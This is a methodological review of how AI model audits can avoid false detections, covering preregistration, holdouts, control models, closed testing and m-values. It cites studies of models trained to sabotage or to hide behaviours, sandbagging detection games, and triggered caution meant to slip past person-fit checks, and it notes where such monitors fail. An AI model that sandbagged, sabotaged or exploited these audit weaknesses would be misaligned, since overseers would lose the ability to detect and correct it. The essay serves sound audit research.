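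Sion had already dropped an earlier target, the final place on the rejected path. In 300 trial mazes, that place always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without any information about the path.

Sion did all the searching on development data. Sion tried 17 layers, two sizes of probe, four strengths of regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) and three random seeds, for a total of 408 fits. The best configuration scored only 0.030. A baseline that used seven features of the prompt and the model's own choice, but no activations, scored 0.156. The plan required Sion to test the selected method as it stood rather than change the probe at this point.

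The sealed test set contained 4,800 new mazes, and 293 pairs met the registered conditions. The probe had to beat four baselines but beat only one, which scored zero. The probe scored 0.020, while the text-and-choice baseline scored 0.195. The registered verdict was that the hypothesis had not met its criterion. The plan allowed several follow-up tests only after a success, so Sion didn't run them. Sion also treated the test set as used up and never used it to develop another method.

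The next investigation used the development data again, and Sion labelled it exploratory. It showed that the probe couldn't even identify places printed in the prompt beside the chosen action. An improved probe then scored about 0.69 on the original question. However, each maze had only two places at the second step, one on each path, so identifying the chosen one revealed the other. A control that worked by this elimination scored 0.818. The probe's score would have looked like a striking discovery if reported without the control. Sion had drafted a new confirmatory plan for the improved probe, but suspended it before generating any test data.

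The repaired design had two possible continuations on the rejected path and swapped them between paired mazes, so the chosen path no longer revealed the answer. In the main condition, the activations representing the candidate places were identical in both mazes. A guess would now be right half the time.

Sion also corrected the statistics before collecting the new data. The first scoring rule counted pairs in which both answers were right and assumed a chance rate of 0.25. In a simulation, a probe had no information about the right answers but always gave opposite answers to the two mazes. It got both answers right in half the pairs, and under the rule the result counted as a discovery every time.

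The first run of the repaired design scored 0.479 (p = 0.75). Sion called it inconclusive because the probe had also failed an easier task about the chosen path, scoring 0.399 when 0.80 was required. With more data and a layer selected on the easier task, the probe passed that task with a score of 0.886. On the rejected path it scored 0.521 (p = 0.18), which isn't significantly better than guessing.

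With the prompt's rules in a different order, the score was 0.703 (p < 0.0001). In that version, the activations at the candidate places could also differ between the two mazes, so the test no longer isolated what the model held just before answering. Sion reports this result as exploratory too.

Sion claims that the registered probe failed and that the later one, which could do the easier tasks, detected no signal about the rejected path in the main condition. The paper doesn't claim either that the model has this information or that it lacks it. It also claims no findings about consciousness or welfare, although it presents its methods as useful for AI welfare research. Sion decided against a new sealed test. If the real advantage over guessing were only 2 percentage points, a test on 600 new groups of mazes would have had about a 35 per cent chance of detecting it, and another null result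 would have been easy to mistake for a refutation.

The two later investigations were unplanned widening, but they don't mislead, because the paper reports the failed test first and keeps the later results separate. A weakness of the plan was that it didn't require the probe to pass an easy task before Sion opened the sealed data, so Sion used the only test set on a probe that already looked broken. A plan for a staged audit should include such a check, or its first null result will be hard to interpret.

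### Does preregistration work in practice?

In medicine, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease published before 2000 with those published later. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, for which researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop. For example, standard treatment had improved, which makes a further benefit harder to show.

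In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96 per cent reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of the 71 registered reports. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, so the difference doesn't measure bias alone.

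Ordinary preregistration, without a journal's commitment to publish, has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in Practice* (2024), van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not have a lower rate of positive results or smaller effects. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments and found less evidence of p-hacking where researchers had registered a detailed analysis plan, but not where they had only registered the study.

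The search can widen because researchers often don't follow their plans. The Transmitter's neuroscience newsletter, *Null and Noteworthy*, describes how the psychologist Peter Clayson and his team studied brain-wave research. They found 385 registered plans, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of those papers (16 per cent) followed their plans completely, and on average 60 per cent of the details matched. Clayson doesn't suspect fraud, and thinks busy researchers give low priority to reporting small changes, especially ones they expect to make no difference.

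Incomplete reporting is also common. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz cites a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments left out at least one registered hypothesis. He also describes a Dutch clinical trial in which observers saw researchers make some decisions without realizing there were alternatives. Researchers can't register choices they don't know they are making, which supports Rubin's point that plans in practice leave room for an unknown number of analyses.

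On this evidence, a detailed plan that somebody compares with the final report does more good than registration alone. This comparison is easier in an audit because much of an audit runs as code. If the plan includes the code that selects the families and applies the thresholds, a reviewer can check for departures automatically.

### Could an auditor write the plan afterwards?

Vaccaro discusses the objection that researchers can explore widely, find a version that works, and register only that version. This is a serious problem for audits because an auditor can run the whole search in an afternoon, register the successful part, and run it again the next day. She tries to prevent this with a template in which researchers give the history of their pilot tests and state that data collection hasn't begun. She concedes that people can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

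*CONFIRM* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that analyse brain scans. The system freezes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outcome data, and gives the plan a cryptographic hash, a code calculated from its contents, so that later changes can be detected. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) recorded each prediction before the relevant data existed or had been read. It listed which predictions passed, failed or could not be scored, and set aside three unexamined training runs for a later replication.

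A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that its author wrote it before seeing the results. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges that its time-stamped plans are local records, not entries in an independent registry. With local records, a dishonest researcher could also freeze twenty plans and publish only the one that succeeded.

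Disclosing earlier work helps if the researcher is honest. The registration for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) states that three of the training runs in one experiment came before the freeze and ten after it. It would be safer if the developer released the model to the auditor only after a third party had received the plan. The developer could also log every query, which would reveal an undeclared rehearsal. Neither measure requires trusting the auditor, though both give the developer some control over the audit.

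Vaccaro attributes another objection to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt the value of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it makes searching easy. Horton and his colleagues have a point when anyone can repeat the test, since new runs will expose a lucky result, though they won't expose an unrepresentative scenario.

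Maziarz's own objection applies even to researchers who write their plans honestly and follow them exactly. Journals reward novel results, and results often depend on small details of design. Researchers who know their field can therefore register a design that is likely to produce a publishable result, which he calls "pre-hacking". For example, a drug usually looks better when compared with a sugar pill than with a placebo that imitates its side effects. Different teams will register different designs, and the field will accumulate sound studies that contradict each other.

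Twenty audit firms could each register one family and test the same clean model at the 5 per cent level. Each firm's error rate would be correct, but together they would be as likely to produce a false detection as one auditor who tested twenty families. A public registry would let readers see all twenty plans and count the failures. Maziarz doubts that such counts are enough, because differences in design can produce more conflicting results than chance alone would.

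He suggests that researchers analyse their data in many defensible ways and report the whole range. Researchers can do this within Vaccaro's template by registering a full set of models and prompts, together with a rule for combining the results. If the twenty firms agreed on such a set and shared one error budget, no firm could gain by choosing a favourable design, and a detection by one firm would already account for the other nineteen searches.

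## What can held-out data and control models show?

An auditor who didn't write a plan before the search can still test a finding on data the search didn't use, however disorganized the search was. Running the same search on control models shows how often it would falsely flag a clean model.

### One look at the holdout

Suppose an auditor records 1,000 conversations with the audited model and randomly sets 500 aside as a holdout. The auditor searches the other 500 freely, trying any number of layers and probes, and picks the strongest result. The auditor then tests only that result on the holdout, at a 5 per cent threshold.

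If the model is clean, the winning result comes from chance patterns in the first 500 conversations. Those patterns are unrelated to the other 500, so the result passes there 5 per cent of the time, whether the search covered one layer or eighty. The auditor doesn't have to count the tests in the search, and unplanned choices about the analysis don't raise that rate as long as the auditor makes them all before opening the holdout. An auditor who tests three results on the holdout has to correct for three tests, but not for the thousands run during the search.

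The method reduces statistical power, because the search and the final test each get only half the data. The two halves must also be properly separate. If the auditor puts tokens from the same answer on both sides of the split, or rescales the activations using all 1,000 conversations, information about the holdout leaks into the search.

### Going back after a failure

If a result fails on the holdout, the auditor may return to the search, find another candidate and test it on the same 500 conversations. This widens the search again, now on the holdout. If the auditor learns only that each earlier candidate failed, each test adds at most 5 percentage points to the chance of a false detection, so eight tests bring it to at most 40 per cent.

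The damage can be much greater if the auditor sees scores instead of only pass or fail. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain this by counting the answers an analyst could have received. An auditor who stops at the first pass has seen only failures until then, so the answers can't affect which candidate comes next. An exact score could take thousands of values, and each could lead the auditor to a different candidate that fits the chance patterns in that holdout.

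They demonstrated the problem with 20,000 simulated examples, each with 10,000 attributes and one of two labels. Everything was random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples. The simulated analyst worked as follows:

1. Split the examples into a training set and a holdout of 10,000 each.
2. Keep only the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each.
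3. Combine the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the holdout.

The measured accuracy was over 63 per cent on both sets. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass step 2 by luck. Each is only slightly better than chance on the holdout, but their small advantages add up. The analyst had used the holdout only to check the attributes, which looks like careful practice.

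Standard resampling methods such as cross-validation wouldn't have helped, because they also use the same data for choosing and checking. The safe remedy was to collect a new holdout after each use, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues write in *The reusable holdout* that this is expensive, so researchers often don't do it.

Hardt's 2015 blog post *The reusable holdout* describes how this happens in machine-learning competitions. Teams repeatedly submit a model, see its score on hidden data and adjust the model. Eventually the public score keeps rising after the true performance has stopped improving. Reuse isn't always so harmful. Kamitani and Shirakawa mention a heavily reused benchmark for which researchers built a fresh test set. Accuracy was much lower on the new set, but the researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new data.

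### A holdout that can answer many questions

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data and submits each quantity to be checked, such as a probe's accuracy. Thresholdout then takes these steps:

1. Calculate the quantity on the training set and on the holdout.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
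3. If the gap is smaller, return the training value. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout value with some noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise limits any single example's influence on the answers, an idea from privacy research. The analyst therefore learns about the population without learning the quirks of the sample. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within its tolerance of 0.04. When 20 of the attributes had a weak but real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

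The number of questions a reusable holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, but the number of times the training data may mislead the analyst can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a weakness and proposes a method that accepts a broader class of hypotheses. The limit is a particular problem for unplanned widening, because every chance finding that fails on the holdout counts toward it.

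The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose an auditor wants answers to eight questions, all within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. The theorem requires about a million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Eight separate samples of about 290 examples each, or 2,300 in total, would give the same assurance by a standard bound. Dwork and colleagues don't intend their theoretical settings for direct use, and their simulation worked with much looser ones on 10,000 examples. Still, an auditor who can easily generate new conversations will usually do better to collect a fresh holdout for each test.

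### Decoys and a holdout together

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure that searches for patterns in a language model's mistakes, such as failing more often on long questions. JANUS combines a holdout with a way of estimating how much of what the search finds is due to chance. An auditor could use it to study suspicious answers instead of wrong ones.

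1. Fix a list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, without looking at the errors in the data to be analysed. Split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout.
2. For each property, subtract the error rate on discovery questions without it from the rate on those with it. The difference is called the lift.
3. Make decoys. Pick a property at random, shuffle its yes and no labels among the discovery questions, and calculate the lift again. Repeat this 100 or 200 times.
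4. For each possible threshold, count the real properties and the decoys whose lift is at least that large in either direction, and estimate what share of the real ones passed by luck.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which this share is 10 per cent or less. If there is none, report nothing.
6. Recalculate the lift of each selected property on the holdout. Report it only if the direction is the same, the lift is at least 10 percentage points and both groups contain enough questions.

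With L real properties and K decoys, of which R and D pass the threshold, the estimate in step 4 is:

estimated false discovery proportion = (L/K) × D / max(1, R)

Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass. Since 4 per cent of the decoys passed, about 0.4 of the 10 properties should pass by luck. That is about 6.7 per cent of the 6 that passed, so this threshold is acceptable.

The team first tested JANUS on a task where they knew what to expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and some questions needed three lookups instead of one. It answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, with an error rate of 65 per cent on the questions that needed three lookups and 7.5 per cent on the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved the three-lookup questions, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late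 in the tables.

JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks: 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 115 from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. SliceLine, an existing search tool, still picked out a group of LongBench questions that the model got wrong 93 per cent of the time, but nobody knows whether that pattern is real.

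In a separate analysis of LongBench with a different split, questions dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than other questions in the discovery data (p = 0.008). On the holdout, the difference was 5 points. The discovery result would also have failed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 34 properties tested.

### How often does JANUS report a pattern that isn't there?

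To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors among the questions, which removed any real pattern, and ran the procedure 50,000 times on each dataset. They tested Benjamini–Hochberg in the same way, using a 10 per cent false discovery rate followed by the same holdout check. The table gives the share of runs that selected or reported at least one false pattern.

| Dataset | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
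|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. A property can pass on its own there if its lift is larger than every decoy's. If all 41 properties and 100 decoys were equally random, a property would have the largest lift 41 times in 141, or 29 per cent of the time. Ties and overlap between the properties probably explain why the actual figure was lower. With 1,000 decoys, false discoveries fell from about 23 to 10 per cent, and false reports after the holdout check from 8.4 to 3.7 per cent.

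The holdout check let through more than a third of the false discoveries on LongBench because it isn't a significance test. If only five of the 60 holdout questions have a property, chance alone produces a lift of 10 points in the required direction about a third of the time. Checking a holdout once limits false detections to 5 per cent only if the auditor uses a significance test at the 5 per cent level.

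JANUS also misses most moderate effects. In simulations with one real pattern, it confirmed a difference of 5 percentage points in at most 1 per cent of runs, 10 points in at most 4 per cent and 15 points in at most 10 per cent. It confirmed the pattern in 80 per cent of runs only when the difference reached about 37 points with the first two designs and 47 with the LongBench one. The null results on the two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model has no moderate weaknesses.

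An auditor disappointed by such a result might split the same data again. When the team checked its results with 200 random splits, JANUS reported something from LongBench in six of them. At that rate, an auditor who drew 50 new splits would have about a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one report. Repantis and colleagues warn that repeated splits of the same results don't count as independent confirmation.

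### What can an auditor hold out?

An auditor can send a model as many new prompts as needed, so confirming a suspected habit is often easy. In the phone company example, where the suspected rate of praise is 25 per cent and the ordinary rate is 10 per cent, sixty new prompts are enough. If the auditor requires at least 11 praising answers, an ordinary model reaches that threshold 3.4 per cent of the time and a model with the habit reaches it 91 per cent of the time. These rates are the same however many themes the auditor searched before settling on phones.

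The auditor still has to decide what should be new about the second test:

| What is new | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Answers to the same prompts | A lucky run of answers |
| Prompts on the same theme | A result that depended on a few odd prompts |
| Scenarios | A habit confined to one setting |
| The source of the prompts | Accidental differences between suspicious and harmless prompts |

Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that the false positive rate in negative controls depends on whether the new data come from the same people and sessions, from new ones, or from a different kind of situation. They recommend reporting which of these applies along with the rate.

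A random split won't expose a confound such as prompt length, because both halves contain it. The probes on the untrained BERT also passed this kind of check.

New prompts also cannot show that the audited model is unusual. The test with 60 prompts assumed that ordinary models praise the company in 10 per cent of their answers. If the company makes the best-known phone, ordinary models may praise it in 25 per cent of their answers to these prompts. An audited model that does the same will keep testing positive even though it is ordinary. To find out whether it is unusual, the auditor has to send the same prompts to other models.

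### Running the whole audit on a clean model

Comparing one finding with a clean model is a useful check, but it doesn't measure the audit's false detection rate. Suppose an auditor searches eight layers, finds a feature in the sixth, and then tests only the sixth layer of a clean model. That test has a 5 per cent chance of a false detection, while the full audit has a 34 per cent chance because it searches all eight layers. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this kind of control shallow, and say that a control must go through the whole analysis, including the rules for selecting what to report.

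Repeating an audit on a clean model includes repeating its rule for widening the search. The auditor starts with the planned family, moves on to the next if they find nothing, and stops where the original audit would have stopped. The share of these runs that end in a detection estimates the false detection rate. This estimate accounts for overlapping tests and vague labels without anyone having to count them.

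The auditor can choose among several kinds of control:

- **Shuffled labels** leave only chance. They show how often the search finds a pattern in noise.
- **Random networks** have the architecture but have learned nothing. They show whether a finding depends on training.
- **Clean trained models** have ordinary habits and oddities. They show how often the audit mistakes these for the property sought.

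An audit could pass a test on shuffled labels and still wrongly flag most clean models, as the blue team did in the sandbagging game. So a claim that a model has a hidden objective needs clean trained models as controls.

Control runs are hard to do with human investigators because they remember the first search, and if they widened it on impulse, they have no rule to repeat. An AI investigator like the one Sheshadri and colleagues built can start again with no memory and the same instructions, so running it on clean models would mainly take computing time. The instructions would have to let it conclude that nothing is wrong, and it mustn't be able to tell a control from the real case.

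### How many clean runs are enough?

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing its models. The test included three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and two benign models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model.

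That is encouraging, but clean results on two models are weak evidence about the rate of false alarms. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only false-alarm rates above 78 per cent.

If an audit makes no detections in 59 independent runs on clean models, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it falsely flags fewer than 5 per cent of clean models. An audit that falsely flags a share f of clean models has a (1 − f)^n chance of making no detections in n independent runs. When f is 5 per cent, this chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 10 per cent takes 29 runs without a detection, and showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299.

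A good audit can easily fail this test. If its true false-detection rate is 2 per cent, it has only a 30 per cent chance of completing 59 runs without a false detection. An auditor who wants to allow for one false detection needs 93 runs to support the same limit. The auditor should choose the number of runs before starting, because otherwise they could keep adding runs until the result looked acceptable.

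The 59 runs must also use independent examples of the models in question. Running an investigator 59 times on one clean model measures how often it accuses that model. Another clean model may have a harmless quirk that triggers an accusation every time. Using 59 variants of one base model is better than using a single model, but the variants may all share a quirk or all lack it.

Control models, like held-out data, become less reliable for measuring error once the auditor has used them to revise the audit. Suppose the audit flags three of 59 clean models, the auditor works out why and changes the instructions, and the next round flags none. The auditor has now fitted the audit to those models and needs new ones to measure its error rate.

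### A threshold set by 171 models

Audits that need only models' answers can use many models. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers to eight safety benchmarks from up to 192 models. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, uses all the answers together to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. On the harmful-request benchmarks, higher ability means refusing more of the requests.

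The theory can also be used to spot odd answer patterns. A student who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have cheated, even if the total looks normal. The researchers calculated a score for this oddity, called person-fit, for 171 models on 196 harmful requests. They set the threshold to flag the oddest 10 per cent of those models. They describe the 10 per cent as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine unnecessarily.

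They then used system prompts to make models act more cautiously than usual during the test. The person-fit score flagged 90 per cent of runs in which the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97 per cent of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It flagged only 35 per cent of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because uniform caution looks like ordinary strictness.

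Because the threshold comes from real models, readers can calculate a flag's likelihood ratio. For caution in a single category, the ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9. If one model in ten behaved this way, half of the flags would be correct.

A second test compares a model's estimated ability with its past results, and it caught 84 per cent of the uniformly cautious runs. Together the two tests caught at least 94 per cent of each kind of run. But the 10 per cent false-positive rate applies only to the person-fit test. An auditor who adds the second test after person-fit finds nothing has widened the search, and needs to run both tests on the genuine models to learn their combined false-positive rate.

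The calibration has other limits. With 171 models, the true false-positive rate for a new model could plausibly be from 6 to 15 per cent. That range would be wider if related models behave alike, because 36 of the full set of 192 come from the Qwen family. The researchers assumed that these models were answering normally. They also point out that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch than one following a system prompt.

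Work on identifying models through an online service shows why controls must go through the same scoring as the model being audited. When researchers sent the same questions to a service twice, the scored results typically differed on 2.8 per cent of items with one benchmark and its scoring method, and on 25 per cent with another. A difference of 20 per cent could therefore be strong evidence that the provider had changed the model if it came from the first benchmark, but no evidence if it came from the second.

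### Which models make good controls?

An ideal control would differ from the audited model only in the property in question. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* comes close with a game in which a red team trains two similar models, one on benign data alone and one on data that also contain a hidden harmful behaviour. The two perform almost identically on benign data. Given hints, the blue team identified the compromised image classifier every time with adversarial attacks, which look for inputs that make a model fail. Compromised language models were harder to identify, and effective methods needed some hint about where the behaviour would appear.

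A matched pair of models removes many differences unrelated to the compromise, but the blue team in this game knew that one of the two was compromised. It could identify the right model just by deciding which looked worse. An ordinary auditor would also need pairs in which both models are clean, to measure how often the same method finds a meaningless difference.

Outside such games, usually only the developer can produce a close match, by repeating part of the training without the suspect data. Other auditors must use earlier versions, models of similar size from other companies, or open models that they have trained further on harmless material. An older version from the same developer resembles the audited model most closely, but it may have the same hidden behaviour. If it does, comparing the two will not reveal the behaviour, and a correct detection in the control will look like a false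 alarm. A model from another company is less likely to share the behaviour, but it is more likely to differ in harmless ways.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that how they trained their models strongly affected how often planted behaviours were detected. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations. False alarms may well vary with training too, so an auditor of a heavily fine-tuned model should include controls that have had as much fine-tuning, but for innocent purposes. Some should have conspicuous but harmless habits, like the double negatives that triggered the probes in the sandbagging game.

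A model that the auditor used during the search can't also be the control that calibrates the search. Suppose the auditor looks for features that separate the audited model from ordinary model A. Any two models differ in many ways, so the search will probably find some. To learn whether those differences are unusual, the auditor should repeat the search with ordinary model B in place of the audited model. If the features that separate B from A look equally suspicious, the original ones are weak evidence of a problem.

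Sometimes no clean control exists. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that removing a property may also remove the surface signs people use to judge it. In that case, they suggest relying on agreement among several imperfect controls. An auditor might find that the procedure flags 2 per cent of older versions, 6 per cent of other companies' models and 15 per cent of models with harmless quirks. An average of these rates would depend on how many models of each kind the auditor happened to collect. The auditor would tell readers more by reporting all three rates and saying which group the audited model most resembles.

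## What should be reported when an unplanned search has already happened?

An auditor who has widened a search without planning to can still give readers a search record, which is a complete list of the families, tests and settings they tried, including those they abandoned. Readers can use it to estimate the error rate, and other auditors can use it to repeat the search on a clean model.

### Rebuilding the search record

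Auditors who kept no record as they worked can often rebuild one from their logs. They should work through the logs in chronological order, because the record has to show what they knew before each decision.

| What to recover | Where it may survive |
|---|---|
| Families tried | Layer numbers, autoencoder names and prompt files in the code and commands |
| Tests per family | Loops in the code, rows in the results files |
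| Settings changed | Version history, configuration files, random seeds |
| Results seen before each decision | Printed output, plots and messages, with their times |
| Searches abandoned | Crashed jobs, deleted branches, the provider's usage records |

If the record of the search still has gaps, the auditor can report a range for the chance of a false detection. Suppose the logs contain results for eight layers, and a deleted folder may have held results for four more. If each layer independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false detection, the chance of at least one is between 34 and 46 per cent.

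The fourth row is usually the hardest to fill in. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an AI agent's context comes partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider. This can make it hard to work out exactly what the agent saw.

The logs can also be very long. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a tool from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs that arranges an agent's work on a timeline and links each entry to the original transcript. They tried it on a machine-learning research project in which an agent had generated 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them in work delegated to 79 sub-agents. Anyone who read only the main transcript would have missed most of the work. The agent had also received 57 messages from a human operator. In an audit, such messages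 could show where a person saw a null result and asked for another search.

Transect extracts some events directly, such as operator messages and token counts, and uses language models to label the rest. Pilditch and colleagues warn that the choice of labelling model and instructions also creates forking paths. The tool labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. An auditor counting tests should therefore count them in the code and results files, and use the labels only to find where the tests are.

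Keeping the raw output lets researchers fix recording errors later. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how language models react when a tool occasionally fails. The software had recorded blank confidence scores for one group of replies, even when the model had volunteered a score. Mao had kept the replies, and recovered 348 scores from 2,118 of them without repeating any trials.

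### What the logs leave out

Logs don't record ideas the auditor dropped without running anything, or what the auditor would have done with different results. If the auditor changed direction after glancing at a plot, the logs may show the new direction but not the reason. The auditor can add these details from memory and label them as recollections.

When an AI agent does the analysis, a new kind of display can supply some of the missing alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) propose showing users the reasonable paths an agent didn't take and their outcomes. They tested the idea on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each person gave an opinion on a research question before and after seeing either one analysis with an extreme result or a set of three or nine analyses.

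People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result less weight, by about 0.28 on a scale where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it completely. Seeing nine analyses seemed to help only slightly more than seeing three. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, which suggests that readers of an audit won't think of the missing analyses by themselves.

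The alternatives in the study came from human experts, and an agent that draws its own map may leave out important paths. A path map also includes paths the auditor may never have tried, so a report that mixes it with the record of what the auditor did try could make a narrow search look thorough.

### How many of the findings are real?

An auditor with a complete set of results may want to pick out the most interesting ones. Most corrections for multiple testing determine which results to report. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) instead lets the researcher pick any set of results, even after seeing them all, and uses an older procedure called closed testing to calculate a minimum for how many of them are real.

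Suppose an auditor lists three themes in advance and tests whether a model praises a company unusually often when discussing each one. The p-values are 0.01 for phones, 0.06 for cars and 0.08 for banks.

1. Test every theme, every pair of themes and all three together. The null hypothesis for a pair is that the model is ordinary on both themes. If the tests are independent, Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and compares the product with a threshold.
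2. Reject a null hypothesis only if its own test and the tests of all larger combinations containing it are significant.
3. For any chosen set of themes, find the largest combination within it that step 2 didn't reject. That many of the themes could be ordinary, and the others must be real findings.

| Combination | Product of p-values | Threshold | Reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.01 | 0.05 | Yes |
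| Cars | 0.06 | 0.05 | No |
| Banks | 0.08 | 0.05 | No |
| Phones and cars | 0.0006 | 0.0087 | Yes |
| Phones and banks | 0.0008 | 0.0087 | Yes |
| Cars and banks | 0.0048 | 0.0087 | Yes |
| All three | 0.000048 | 0.0018 | Yes |

The auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the finding about phones is real. Neither cars nor banks passes the test alone, but the test rejects the hypothesis that neither finding is real. The auditor can therefore conclude that at least one of them is real, which makes at least two of the three overall.

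The chance that any of these statements is wrong is at most 5 per cent. One of the tests covers exactly the combination of themes that are truly ordinary, whichever those are, and it gives a false positive at most 5 per cent of the time. When that test doesn't give a false positive, step 2 prevents any other false rejection, so all the minimums are correct together. The auditor can therefore change the selection as often as they like, as *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out.

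The minimum number of real effects depends heavily on how the auditor tests the combinations. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, shows that with Bonferroni tests, this minimum is the number of results in the set that Holm's method rejects. For the eight p-values used earlier to compare corrections, that number is one. With Fisher's method, at least four of the five smallest p-values would reflect real effects. But Fisher's method needs independent tests, and tests on neighbouring layers of a model aren't independent, so the auditor has to choose the method before seeing the results and be able to justify it.

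Choosing the set afterwards also weakens the conclusion. Goeman and Solari reanalysed data on 22 men, in which a standard selection procedure had picked four of ten body measurements as relevant to body mass. Closed testing could confirm only that at least one of the four was relevant. If the researchers had named those four in advance, it would have confirmed at least two.

Closed testing requires a finite list of hypotheses fixed beforehand. This is the main obstacle for an auditor who has widened a search without planning to, because the list grew in response to the results. The auditor may be able to use a list that doesn't depend on the results, such as every layer of the model, and run one fixed test on all of it. If the earlier results influenced the choice of test, the auditor also needs new data. A "real" finding here means only that a difference exists, and punctuation or prompt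 length could still have caused it.

### Is the reported analysis typical?

Closed testing deals with choosing among hypotheses, but an auditor also chooses among ways to analyse the same data. Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this second kind of choice, called the m-value, short for "multiverse value". Unlike a p-value, which is based on hypothetical new data analysed the same way, the m-value measures how often another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme.

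Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap, which extends their experiment with opposing beliefs by adding agents with no stated belief. The procedure counts every logged analysis that passes the AI review, including those the agents chose not to report. The m-value is twice the share of these analyses whose results lie at least as far out as the reported result, on the same side of the distribution.

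For the immigration question, 60 agents produced the 4,392 analyses that passed. If 44 of those had estimates at least as low as a reported estimate, the reported estimate's m-value would be about 0.02. The whole procedure cost around $100.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that the human teams had reported. If the teams' results had been random draws from the agents' distribution, 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent did. One team had reported an effect more than 12 standard errors below zero, which gives a tiny p-value, but its m-value was 0.03.

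Miao and colleagues see the excess as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but human researchers may also have different habits from AI agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never used. An unusual analysis can also be the best one if most of the agents overlooked an important adjustment.

An m-value therefore has meaning only relative to a stated set of plausible analyses, which depends on the agents' stated beliefs, their instructions and the software that runs them. When the researchers rebuilt the set with another company's agent, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93 per cent of the human analyses. This suggests that the result does not depend much on the choice of agent, but other beliefs or instructions could still change it.

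In an audit, agents could reanalyse the recorded activations with other probes, thresholds and contrast sets. A small m-value would suggest that the finding depends on an unusual choice. A large one wouldn't rule out luck, because every agent would be analysing the same sample, and the pattern could be a chance feature of that sample. The m-value also doesn't account for seven other layers that the auditor searched without success.

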